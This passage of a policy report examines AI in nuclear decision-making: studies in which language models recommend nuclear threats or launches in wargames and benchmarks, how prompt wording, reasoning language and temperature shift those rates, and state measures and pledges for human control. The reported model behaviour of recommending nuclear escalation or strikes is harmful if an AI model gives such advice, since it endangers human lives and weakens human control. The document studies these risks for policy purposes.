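Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single multiple-choice questions instead of a long game. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. The rest covered arms control, whether to acquire nuclear weapons, and how to respond to another country's nuclear programme. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, then put every version to each of eight American and Chinese models five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

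In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. A model that chose at random would pick a nuclear option 40% of the time. The actual rates ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threatening nuclear force rather than using it. Claude never recommended nuclear use. Gemini recommended it most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often.

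The models' answers often varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of escalation questions, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The Chinese model DeepSeek switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options on 42% of the questions.

How often the models recommended nuclear options also depended on the country they were advising, averaging 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences could come from prejudice in the training data or from a fair reading of each country's policy, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no clear effect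 on the other five models.

A model's behaviour in a simulated crisis was a poor predictor of its answers to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but refused arms-control cooperation more often than most. Every model opposed acquiring nuclear weapons in almost every answer.

### Does the language matter?

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision in a contest between two fictional countries. Only the country they advised had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the contest with no risk of retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality, and said that the leaders expected to win.

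Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs even when its side was already winning easily, but in none of the Japanese runs. Four models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in at least 83% of runs in every scenario and language.

A further test separated the language of the question from the language of the reasoning. When Touchent told Claude to write all its analysis in English, its launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. When the question was in English but Claude had to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. The jump to 93% may be the more worrying result for anyone building a tool, because a request to think carefully in English looks harmless. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may explain the restraint, but could not test this.

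Across the three studies, GPT-5.2 appears either very cautious or very aggressive, depending on the test.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Payne's game, no deadline | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne's game, with a deadline | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent's risk-free strike, in English | All 90 runs |
| Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions | Under 2% of answers |

Some of the gap between the long game and the single questions comes from what the researchers counted. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in each decision would seem cautious, but if both players had that chance, 47% of average-length games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules and the stories, which gave GPT-5.2 different reasons to escalate.

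### Simple changes that reduced escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran one scenario from the 2024 wargame to see whether an ordinary user could make a model less aggressive. They deliberately chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. In some runs they lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. In others they added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. They ran each version ten times.

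| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on how conflicts escalate | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Request to weigh aims against the risk of provoking the opponent | 4.61 | 28% |
| Request to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model to write down its thoughts on avoiding escalation before it acted helped much more than giving it facts about escalation. With that instruction, nuclear actions fell from about six across all ten runs to none. The countries still became more hostile over the 14 days, but more slowly.

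Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the alarming behaviour is easy to change, but they tested only one small model. They also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would score well too. Being easy to change could also be a problem, since a user who wanted aggressive advice could presumably get it with a few words. Lower temperature makes a model more consistent, but consistent answers can still be dangerous. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

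### Are the models more aggressive than people?

No humans played Payne's game, so nobody knows how they would have behaved in it. The New York Post still reported that AI models were more willing than people to start a nuclear war, and AI Frontiers called the headline accurate. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison.

The most direct comparison is a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne writes that the study found the models significantly more aggressive. Touchent quotes the study's milder wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". The simulation had no nuclear options, so it provides no evidence about whether models are quicker than experts to use nuclear weapons.

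In the wargame with 115 human teams described in the previous section, at most 21% of the teams in any group used nuclear weapons. That is far below 95%, but the comparison is rough because those teams made fewer decisions and did not gain territory by choosing the more extreme action. Games may also make people more aggressive than they would be in office, since players come wanting to act and their decisions don't kill anyone.

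### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

Payne attributes the escalation mainly to the models rather than the rules of the game. All three models behaved differently under the same rules, which is hard to explain by the rules alone. He suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like the ones rated highly. He thinks this training makes a model reluctant to escalate, but that enough pressure can overcome the reluctance. The 2024 wargame gives this some support, because the model that escalated most was the only one without such training.

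*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the models' behaviour to the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would learn the exaggeration. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

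In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, suspect that escalation comes from how the game is set up. They simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, whose AI players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. The countries avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which differences from Payne's game mattered.

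Payne's rules support their suspicion. The more extreme action always gained territory, and the score did not count deaths. A threat against cities earned no more territory than an ordinary nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable. The models did not see the numbers, but they could see how territory changed after each turn. Conceding almost guaranteed a loss of territory, which may be why no model ever did it. Touchent's contest went further by making a launch the winning move, although Claude's frequent refusals to launch show that the rules don't completely determine what a model does.

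The models may also have treated the crises as fiction. Several refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all of them answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. A model that acts ruthlessly in a game would not necessarily advise a real general to do the same. However, the models in the benchmark rarely refused to advise real, named countries. Military planners also use wargames for serious purposes, so a real request might look a lot like a game.

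### What remains true of a model that only advises

These simulations provide little evidence about whether a machine would start a nuclear war, because no nuclear-armed state is known to let a machine make that decision. They also do not show how officials would respond to a model's advice. People often resist such advice when it is given as an explicit recommendation.

The advice language models give on escalation depends heavily on factors unrelated to the crisis, including which model the staff use, what aim they give it, how they word the question, what language it reasons in, and chance. Suppose a model proposes a nuclear threat one time in five when asked a particular question. An officer who asks once will probably not see that option, but if five offices ask separately, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. That office may then add a nuclear threat to the list of options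 for the president, and nobody there would know that the proposal was partly due to chance.

This evidence is strongest for models that propose or rank options, since that is what the researchers tested. None of these studies checked whether a model that summarises intelligence reports makes a rival look more hostile than the reports do, although models are more likely to be used for that than for recommending a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues also note that a finished product, with its own instructions and documents, may behave differently from the models they tested. Test results for the underlying model therefore don't show whether the product is cautious or dangerous.

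## What can a state change in its own system?

Many of the weaknesses described so far are in a government's own procedures, so the government can fix them without a rival's agreement. It can check who is calling, keep its sources of evidence separate, and test its software together with the people who use it. It can also give its leader more time to decide, which would probably reduce the danger most but is the most disputed change.

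### Checking who is speaking

The codes on the president's card protect outgoing orders, and similar checks could protect a leader from false incoming messages. Staff who receive an unexpected call from a foreign leader can hang up and call back on a number they already have. If the two governments have exchanged codes beforehand, staff can also ask for the answer to a random challenge, which an impostor using a cloned voice could not give. Calling back might have exposed the hoax of November 2008, when Pakistani officials trusted a call that seemed to come from a number at India's foreign ministry.

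The call-back has to reach the supposed caller's own office, though. In 2008 an official at the Indian ministry wrongly told American diplomats that the minister had made the call. Ringing back also takes time, and a genuine leader calling from an unfamiliar phone might give up. Limiting what staff may do with an unverified call would be safer than refusing it. They could listen and take notes, but nobody would change the readiness of forces until the call-back succeeded. To test the rule, a government could have its own people make hoax calls in exercises, and record how many got through and how long genuine calls took to reach the leader.

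A public statement reaches too many people for a call-back to help. A government can instead give it a digital signature:

1. The government publishes a long number called a public key. It keeps a matching private key on a device with no internet connection.
2. When the leader records a statement, software reduces the file to a short fingerprint and signs it with the private key.
3. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the file. If someone has changed even one frame, the check fails.

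If the Karachi port had digitally signed its messages, the hackers who apparently took over its account in May 2025 could still have posted a false one, but they could not have signed it without the private key. A signature would also make it harder to dismiss a rival leader's true reassurance as a deepfake, although an adviser could still say that the leader was lying.

Officials would have to sign everything, because once people expected signatures, a real statement without one would look fake. A leader who hurriedly filmed a denial on a phone during a crisis might not be believed. Social media companies also compress videos, which changes the file, so viewers would have to find the original on the government's website to check its signature. Foreign ministries would probably do that, but most of the public would not. If a forger stole the private key, the result would be worse than having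 no signatures, since people would have a good reason to trust the forgery. An exercise could measure how long a duty officer in an allied capital takes to say whether a statement is genuine.

### What a provenance record proves

Content provenance standards apply the same idea to photographs and footage. The best known, Content Credentials, comes from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of a file's origin and later edits. If the record includes a date, it can show that a video with a new caption is old, which a deepfake detector cannot do.

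The absence of a record is weak evidence that a video is fake while few people use the standard. Suppose that 5% of genuine videos carry a valid record and no fakes do. The absence of a record then multiplies the odds of a fake by only about 1.05. If 95% of genuine videos carried a record, its absence would multiply those odds by 20. A government cannot make every phone company adopt the standard, but it can require its own drones, embassies and satellite contractors to sign what they send, so that an unsigned image in one of those channels would be a strong warning.

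A valid record shows which device or organisation signed a file, but an analyst still has to decide whether to believe that source. A camera can photograph a screen showing a fake and correctly record that it took a new picture, and a hostile government can sign its own forgeries. A state could check its own system by auditing how many official images arrive with their records intact and by having testers try to slip in images without them.

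### Labels that stay attached

Most open-source material will reach analysts without a signature. The briefing can at least state where the material came from and what remains unconfirmed, for example: "This video came from an unknown account. No secret source confirms it. We have not reached the supposed speaker." This addresses the failure behind the false American report on a Chinese ship in spring 2026, in which a chatbot's mistake looked like any other finding.

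The label only helps if it stays attached each time somebody summarises the report or an earlier summary. Software could enforce this by blocking any claim sent without its source. The main risk is that cautious analysts may label everything as unverified, and leaders will then stop reading the labels. In an exercise, testers could insert a doubtful item at the bottom of the chain and ask the person who reads the final briefing how certain it is. The label has failed if that person thinks somebody has confirmed the item.

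### Which uses of AI are safe enough?

Herbert Lin, the Stanford researcher who wrote the crisis scenarios discussed earlier, offers the most practical public guidance on where to use AI in nuclear forces. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sets out five principles:

- People are the most important element of nuclear command, and a promise to keep them "in the loop" does not say enough about what they should do there.
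- The risk of an AI tool depends on the country's whole nuclear posture, including its forces, command arrangements and doctrine.
- Governments probably cannot verify an agreement to limit AI in nuclear forces.
- They can still reduce the risks from their own use of it.
- AI can strengthen human control in some tasks, such as checking the identity of people who enter a weapons site.

For the fourth principle, Lin gives six conditions that each make a use of AI less risky. *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025), a set of slides for the Pugwash scientists' organisation, applies them to the five functions of nuclear command and control. Lin calls the result a "strawman", a first draft for others to criticise.

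| Condition | Force management | Situation monitoring | Planning | Decision-making | Force direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes would have minor consequences | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Companies use AI for something similar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with reservations | Yes |
| A person has time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Testers can compare the output with the truth | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes |
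| Staff can switch off the AI and carry on | Yes | Depends | Sometimes | No | No |
| Something can limit the damage if it fails | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | No |

The conditions in the table weigh in favor of using AI to predict which parts will wear out and against using it to advise a president during an attack. Lin writes that a tool is more likely to make sense the more conditions it meets, although the conditions measure different things and do not fit on a single scale. Counting them could mislead, since a tool that met five might be unacceptable if nobody had time to check its output.

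Lin says people have time to review AI output in situation monitoring. That is true of a report on a missile base but doubtful for a missile warning. In Bruce Blair's timetable, warning teams have about three minutes between the first satellite detection and their report. In principle they could check the satellite data against radar, but the radars will not have detected anything yet. A government that used AI only where people can check its output would let software flag a heat signature, which an officer can look at, but would not let it estimate whether the country launching the missile intends a nuclear war. The government would lose a possibly useful estimate, but no one could have checked that estimate in three minutes.

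Tools also get put to new uses. Lin notes that policymakers should decide most questions about AI, but that the managers of individual programmes are more likely to introduce it. The missile-tracking tool that the Pentagon requested in September 2026 is a plausible example, since software for interceptor crews could end up informing the president without anyone deciding that it should. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, recommends a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before a support tool is used for a more sensitive job. These steps would slow down useful projects. An auditor could check compliance by tracing which software had contributed to the president's briefing.

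The same Pentagon request would allow an alert to start an automated process. A firebreak would stop such a process before it changed the readiness of nuclear forces. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, suggests firebreaks as a subject for talks between nuclear-armed states, but any of these states could build one alone. Engineers could test it by sending a false alert through a copy of the system.

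### Keeping the evidence separate

Dual phenomenology is only useful if the two kinds of sensor stay independent all the way to the person who decides. Engineers could map every route from a sensor to the president's briefing and look for any computer that all of them pass through. FORGE, the new ground system for the warning satellites, could become such a computer when it starts to take in radar data. A second route around it would require money and staff, and may be slower. Engineers can check that the two routes are separate by injecting a fault into one on a test system and seeing whether the other changes.

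Lin writes that an AI system combining all the sensor data in November 1979 would almost certainly have classified the false attack as real. Lin follows the older account, in which somebody loaded a training tape, and argues that only knowledge from outside the command system could have exposed the error. But the satellites had detected nothing, so software with its own connection to them might have flagged the contradiction, even though software that read only the corrupted display would have missed it. Lin's conclusion would hold if the simulation had also reached the sensor feeds.

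The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation proposes using several AI models trained on different data, so that bad training data in one of them is less likely to cause a mistake. This does not help when every model receives the same forged report. Models trained on much of the same internet data may also share more errors than their developers realise.

Keeping sources separate is of little use if the display merges them. A good display would list each original source once, give a range for the probability of an attack, and show which sensors have not yet reported. It would take longer to read than a single score, which is a drawback for someone with seven minutes. After a drill, testers could ask the person playing the president how many independent sources supported the warning. The answer is either right or wrong, so it is easier to score than whether the display "supported good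 judgement".

### Rehearsing with the tool wrong

A president who sees only AI-generated screens is technically still in control, as Lin points out, but has nothing to compare the screens with. The simplest remedy is a way to brief the president without AI. An officer would speak to the sensor sites, look at the basic data and telephone the president. Governments already have most of what this requires, but staff will lose the skill if they rarely use it. Switching off the software without notice during an exercise would show how much slower and less accurate the briefing becomes.

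It is harder to prepare people for software that keeps running but gives wrong answers. Staff who have watched a tool succeed for months need to see it fail, so trainers have to plant errors in drills. In one drill the tool might report an attack that the raw data does not support, and in another it might miss a missile that the data shows. The drills need to run on a separate computer to avoid a repeat of the 1979 alarm. Crews that see too many false attacks may assume that a real one is another drill.

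Proving that a crew is reliable takes many drills. If a crew caught the planted error in 59 out of 59 drills, testers could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 5% of similar errors. To show with the same confidence that it would miss fewer than 1%, they would need 299 drills without a miss, which would take nearly six years at one a week. The drills are still worth running because they would quickly expose a weak crew. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time, and a crew that did the same would have less than a 1% chance of passing all 59 drills.

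The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* would make such tests a standard part of buying AI for the nuclear forces. Testers would measure how often a model confidently invents information, using data like the secret material it would handle in service. They would watch operators use the tool in realistic conditions, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also simulate attacks on the software to see how the software and its operators respond.

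The second kind of test is the most valuable for studying misjudgement, since most published experiments used rested people with nothing at stake. The specialists at the Federation's 2026 meeting also wanted to evaluate people and software together instead of the model alone. They described AI models as "spiky", or very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a general certificate of quality would mean little. In a paper for that meeting, Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the programme for vetting people who work with nuclear weapons should also cover AI. He cites reports of people whose behaviour changed after they used AI systems.

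The proposal is weaker on who would run the tests. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would do so, but Strategic Command is also the main customer for the tools, and its leaders have said they want AI to speed up decisions. Tests by an outside body with the power to delay a system would be more convincing. Kimball wants independent audits and regular reports from military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations. Secrecy will limit what they can publish, but some publication will still be possible. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* recommends openly publishing research on safeguards for high-consequence AI, provided that this does not harm national security.

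### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear systems for ways they could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The review covers weapons, procedures and command arrangements together, so it can reveal problems that tests of a single tool would miss. The United States has conducted two such reviews.

In the first review, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney set up an independent committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. It studied whether the command system could prevent an unauthorised launch and still carry out an authorised one promptly. These aims conflict because every extra lock might fail to open when a launch is authorised. Andreasen (2024) writes in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* that the committee approved more than 50 steps in 1992.

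Much of the 1992 final report is still secret. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds strong evidence for one result, that the Navy had finished adding coded control devices to its missile submarines by 1996 or 1997. These devices guard against a crew that fires without authority, so they would not stop a launch ordered by a deceived president.

The committee also considered devices that could destroy a missile after launch. If a president fired in response to a false warning and staff found the mistake 15 minutes later, such a device could prevent a war. But an enemy who learned how to trigger it could stop a genuine retaliation, and a president might be more willing to launch if the decision seemed reversible. Little is publicly known about what the committee recommended or whether the Pentagon acted on its advice.

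Congress ordered the second review in the defence act for fiscal 2022. It covered the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning systems. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* called for it to address dangers including false warning of an attack. The review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. Its detailed scope and findings remain classified, according to a summary of a meeting on India (NTI, 2025), so the public cannot tell how closely it examined AI. The review ended at least nine months before the Space Force accepted the version of FORGE that now processes missile warnings with machine learning.

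That timing supports the argument of *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), by NTI senior director Isabelle Williams. Williams writes that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can adequately test a technology before using it. AI may undermine all three assumptions. It also spreads across many systems instead of arriving as one piece of hardware, and the companies that build it generally do not understand nuclear operations. Williams therefore wants regular, independent reviews in every nuclear-armed country, covering AI in intelligence, targeting and the wider information environment as well as in nuclear command.

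A government can hold a fail-safe review without a treaty or foreign inspectors, so it is one of the easier measures to start. Knowing whether a review has worked is harder. The submarine devices were a visible result, but a change to software or a checklist may leave no public trace, and a later update can undo it. A government could publish how many recommendations it accepted and when it carried them out, without revealing what they were. The United States has been slow to share the method. By October 2024 it had not approached even the British government about fail-safe reviews, according to NTI's (2025) summary of a meeting on Britain.

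### Should the United States stop relying on launch on warning?

The measures above help people use the few minutes they have. Ending the plan to launch on warning would give them more time by removing the deadline. The president could then wait for radar reports, call Moscow or Beijing, and finally see whether there were any explosions. One panellist at the Federation's 2026 meeting argued that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human contacts let governments move more slowly and with more restraint. A forged video would also be much less dangerous if officials had a day to expose it.

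A government could make this change to different degrees.

| Change | Effect on the president's time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite plans and exercises so that nobody expects a launch before warheads land | The pressure to decide within minutes falls, but a launch remains possible | Silo missiles may be lost in a real attack, and rivals cannot verify the change |
| Lower the alert level, for example by storing warheads apart from missiles | A launch takes hours or days, whatever anyone orders | Putting the warheads back in a crisis could look like preparation for war |
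| Retire the silo missiles | There is nothing left in silos to use or lose | The country depends more heavily on submarines and bombers |

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Lin takes no position on retiring silo missiles, but says that retiring them would obviously reduce the risk from false warnings, since nobody would need to launch them in a hurry.

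A launch on warning is hard to justify even after an alarm has sounded, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose starting a nuclear war by mistake would be 100 times as bad as losing the silo missiles in a real attack. The president should then launch only if the chance of a real attack is above 99%. In the earlier example, two independent alarms meant a 50% chance of an attack on an ordinary day and about 99% in a severe crisis. Even in the crisis, the probability would barely reach the threshold, and it would fall short if a forgery had helped to create the sense of crisis. The figure of 100 is invented, but a low threshold is hard to justify because submarines could retaliate anyway.

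Defenders of the prompt option could accept this calculation and still want to keep the option, because its main purpose is to prevent an attack. An enemy who was sure that the United States would wait could plan to destroy hundreds of missiles in their silos. If the missiles might launch before the warheads arrive, the enemy could use up much of its own force on empty silos. A president who waits also depends on commanders and communications surviving the first explosions. Lowering the alert level creates another danger in a crisis, because both sides might race to ready their missiles and the one that finished first would have a temporary advantage.

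Congress has sided with the defenders. The Cipher Brief reported that the defence bill for fiscal 2022 barred the Pentagon that year from lowering the alert level of the land-based missiles or cutting their number below 400. The ban concerned the missiles' readiness, so it apparently left a president free to change the plans for using them.

The disagreement is about whether the option prevents more nuclear wars than it might start, and nobody can measure either number. But submarines already threaten any attacker with devastating retaliation, so the silo missiles would add much to deterrence only against an enemy that would accept that retaliation but not somewhat more of it. Such an enemy is hard to imagine, whereas false alarms have happened repeatedly. Changing the plans while keeping the missiles ready therefore seems the best first step, because it would preserve some of the uncertainty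 that deters an attacker and avoid a race to restore the alert level. Exercises would need to test whether officers are willing to let the deadline pass and whether the command system still works after a simulated first strike.

The argument is weaker for countries that depend more on land-based missiles, such as Russia. It could also weaken for the United States if AI and better sensors made submarines easier to find, a possibility Lin raises. Leaders who doubted their submarines would survive would have more reason to launch their silo-based missiles early.

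## What have governments promised about human control?

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, China and India) have said publicly that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Some of their promises also cover the information that reaches a leader before the decision, where forged media and decision-support tools could do the most harm. None of the promises defines human control or sets a penalty for breaking the promise. Governments can also test software and change launch plans in secret, so other countries know only what they say in public.

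### From "informing" a decision to making one

The broadest national pledges date from 2022. The United States promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons, Saalman reports. Britain and France joined it that year in a pledge with nearly the same wording. The three governments repeated this pledge in October 2025, promising "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use, according to France's *Explanation of vote* (2025).

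The repetition matters because it committed the Trump administration to a promise made under Biden. The administration published no nuclear posture review of its own in 2025, and its AI Action Plan put competitiveness ahead of regulation.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment, to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It does not cover the software that detects missiles or the reports a president reads before deciding. But it did refer specifically to nuclear weapons, whereas in 2021 China had told the United Nations only that people should control "relevant weapon systems". Saalman notes that China went back to this vaguer phrase in an arms control white paper in November 2025. This may not signal a change of policy, since China is not known to have withdrawn the 2024 pledge.

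The US Congress put a similar principle into law in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checks that a message really comes from a command authority, and the rule that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires human action. The message checks would help against a forged launch order, but not against a forged video that persuades a president to give a real one.

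### Why did no nuclear-armed state vote for resolution 80/23?

Mexico brought the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2025, with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. On 1 December, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), in which member states demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over all of NC3 until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons.

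They also urged nuclear-weapon states to state in published policies that AI systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain voluntarily how they carry out those policies, as far as national security allows. In UN documents, "nuclear-weapon states" usually means the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers. The request to publish policies therefore probably does not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, although the demand for human control is not limited to those five countries.

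The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to UN Press's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six nuclear-armed states voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states abstained.

Most of the reasons in the table come from statements to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, which voted on the draft a month earlier. Russia's are in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) and India's are in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). China's and Pakistan's come from a summary in Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute.

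| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | The resolution is premature, countries have not agreed what AI or human control means, and the discussion belongs mainly among states with nuclear weapons |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | Neither mentioned this draft when explaining its votes on others the day before the committee voted |
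| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the other nuclear powers |
| India | Abstained | The subject needs more discussion, AI could improve NC3, and nobody should stigmatise a whole technology |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text leaves out risks beyond NC3 and ignores differences in how states manage these systems and what they disclose |

None of these governments argued that a machine should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The three Western states repeated their own pledge when they explained their no votes, and India said that humans would make any such decision.

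The Western complaint about balance is partly fair. The resolution mentions that AI might help to verify disarmament, but not that it might expose a false alarm. Yet Australia and Switzerland made much the same criticism and voted in favour, and Japan, which also wanted more balance, only abstained. This point alone hardly seems to justify a vote against. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. This is plausible, especially for three governments that had already promised much of what the Assembly demanded. They may have objected less to the promise than to other countries judging them by it.

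That week the United States objected more strongly to a companion resolution on military AI in general, warning of "a global governance regime". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, considers both American votes consistent with President Trump's aim of dominance in AI. That may have been the motive, but the United States gave a different reason for its vote on nuclear systems.

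Russia's point about definitions is harder to dismiss, because Switzerland, which voted the other way, also said that the text neglected what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular. Switzerland abstained on a paragraph about technical failures, partly because the wording might overstate the risk by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

Some supporters thought the text was too weak. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in order to win over the nuclear-armed states, which still "elected to turn their back". Mexico had stressed that its draft would cost nothing and create no new process.

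The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for autumn 2026, but nobody seems to have reported a vote on a successor. NPT members have not agreed on any wording about AI either. Their 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

### What governments said in late 2026

On 19 October 2026 Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told the First Committee that any decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans". News India Times (2026) presents this as a sharp warning, but India had said almost the same thing when it abstained a year earlier. Like the pledge Biden and Xi made, India's covers only the decision. Tewari also said India was prepared to turn its promise not to use nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal arrangement, which might do more to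 prevent a hurried mistake.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed they needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

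Bessent's version would cover far more than the 2024 pledge, because most military decisions do not involve nuclear weapons. But it is weaker in that it promises only human involvement, and an officer who approves whatever the software proposes is involved in the decision but hardly in control of it. Since nobody published the wording, either government could later say that it had agreed to something else.

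The most recent call came at a conference on 4 December, when the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons asked all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The parties warned about AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems", according to an Associated Press report on the site of WPXI, an American television station. Early warning is the part of the system where the United States already uses machine learning. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, and none belongs to the treaty.

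### The launch decision and the information behind it

| Commitment | Who made it | What people should control |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use |
| Joint pledge, 2022, repeated in 2025 | United States, Britain, France | Much the same |
| Presidents' affirmation, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
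| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | US Congress | The execution of a president's decision |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | All of NC3 |
| Statement to the UN, October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Accounts of the Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | US and Chinese officials | Military decisions made with AI, or AI in general |
| Ban-treaty declaration, December 2026 | 75 states without nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons |

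A president could keep the 2024 promise of human control and still start a war by mistake. Suppose one program wrongly classifies a signal as a missile, and another picks out the intelligence reports that make an attack look likely. The president reads the briefing, thinks for six minutes and orders a launch with a genuine code. Because a person made the decision, neither the United States nor China could accuse the other of breaking the promise.

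The pledge by the three Western governments ought to cover this case, because both programs helped to inform the decision, but it applies only to "critical" actions, which the governments have not defined. Suppose busy operators stopped looking at the missile tracks that the Space Force's proposed filter marks as doubtful. One official might consider each rejection by the software a critical action, since a single error could hide an attack. Another might say the critical action comes later, when an officer tells the president what the sensors show.

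None of the published texts quoted here mentions deepfakes or synthetic media. The General Assembly came closest when it expressed concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and misleading outputs, but it was referring to AI inside a country's own nuclear systems. Its mention of "exploitation or intrusion" might cover an enemy who feeds false data into those systems, but not a fake speech that a president watches on a phone. Pakistan complained that the text leaves out risks beyond NC3. Those could include such a speech, although Mennesson and Harjani do not say which risks Pakistan meant.

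A president fooled by a deepfake still has complete control over the weapons. Human control is a safeguard against a faulty machine only if the person can check the facts independently, and a successful forgery removes that ability.

### What would count as control?

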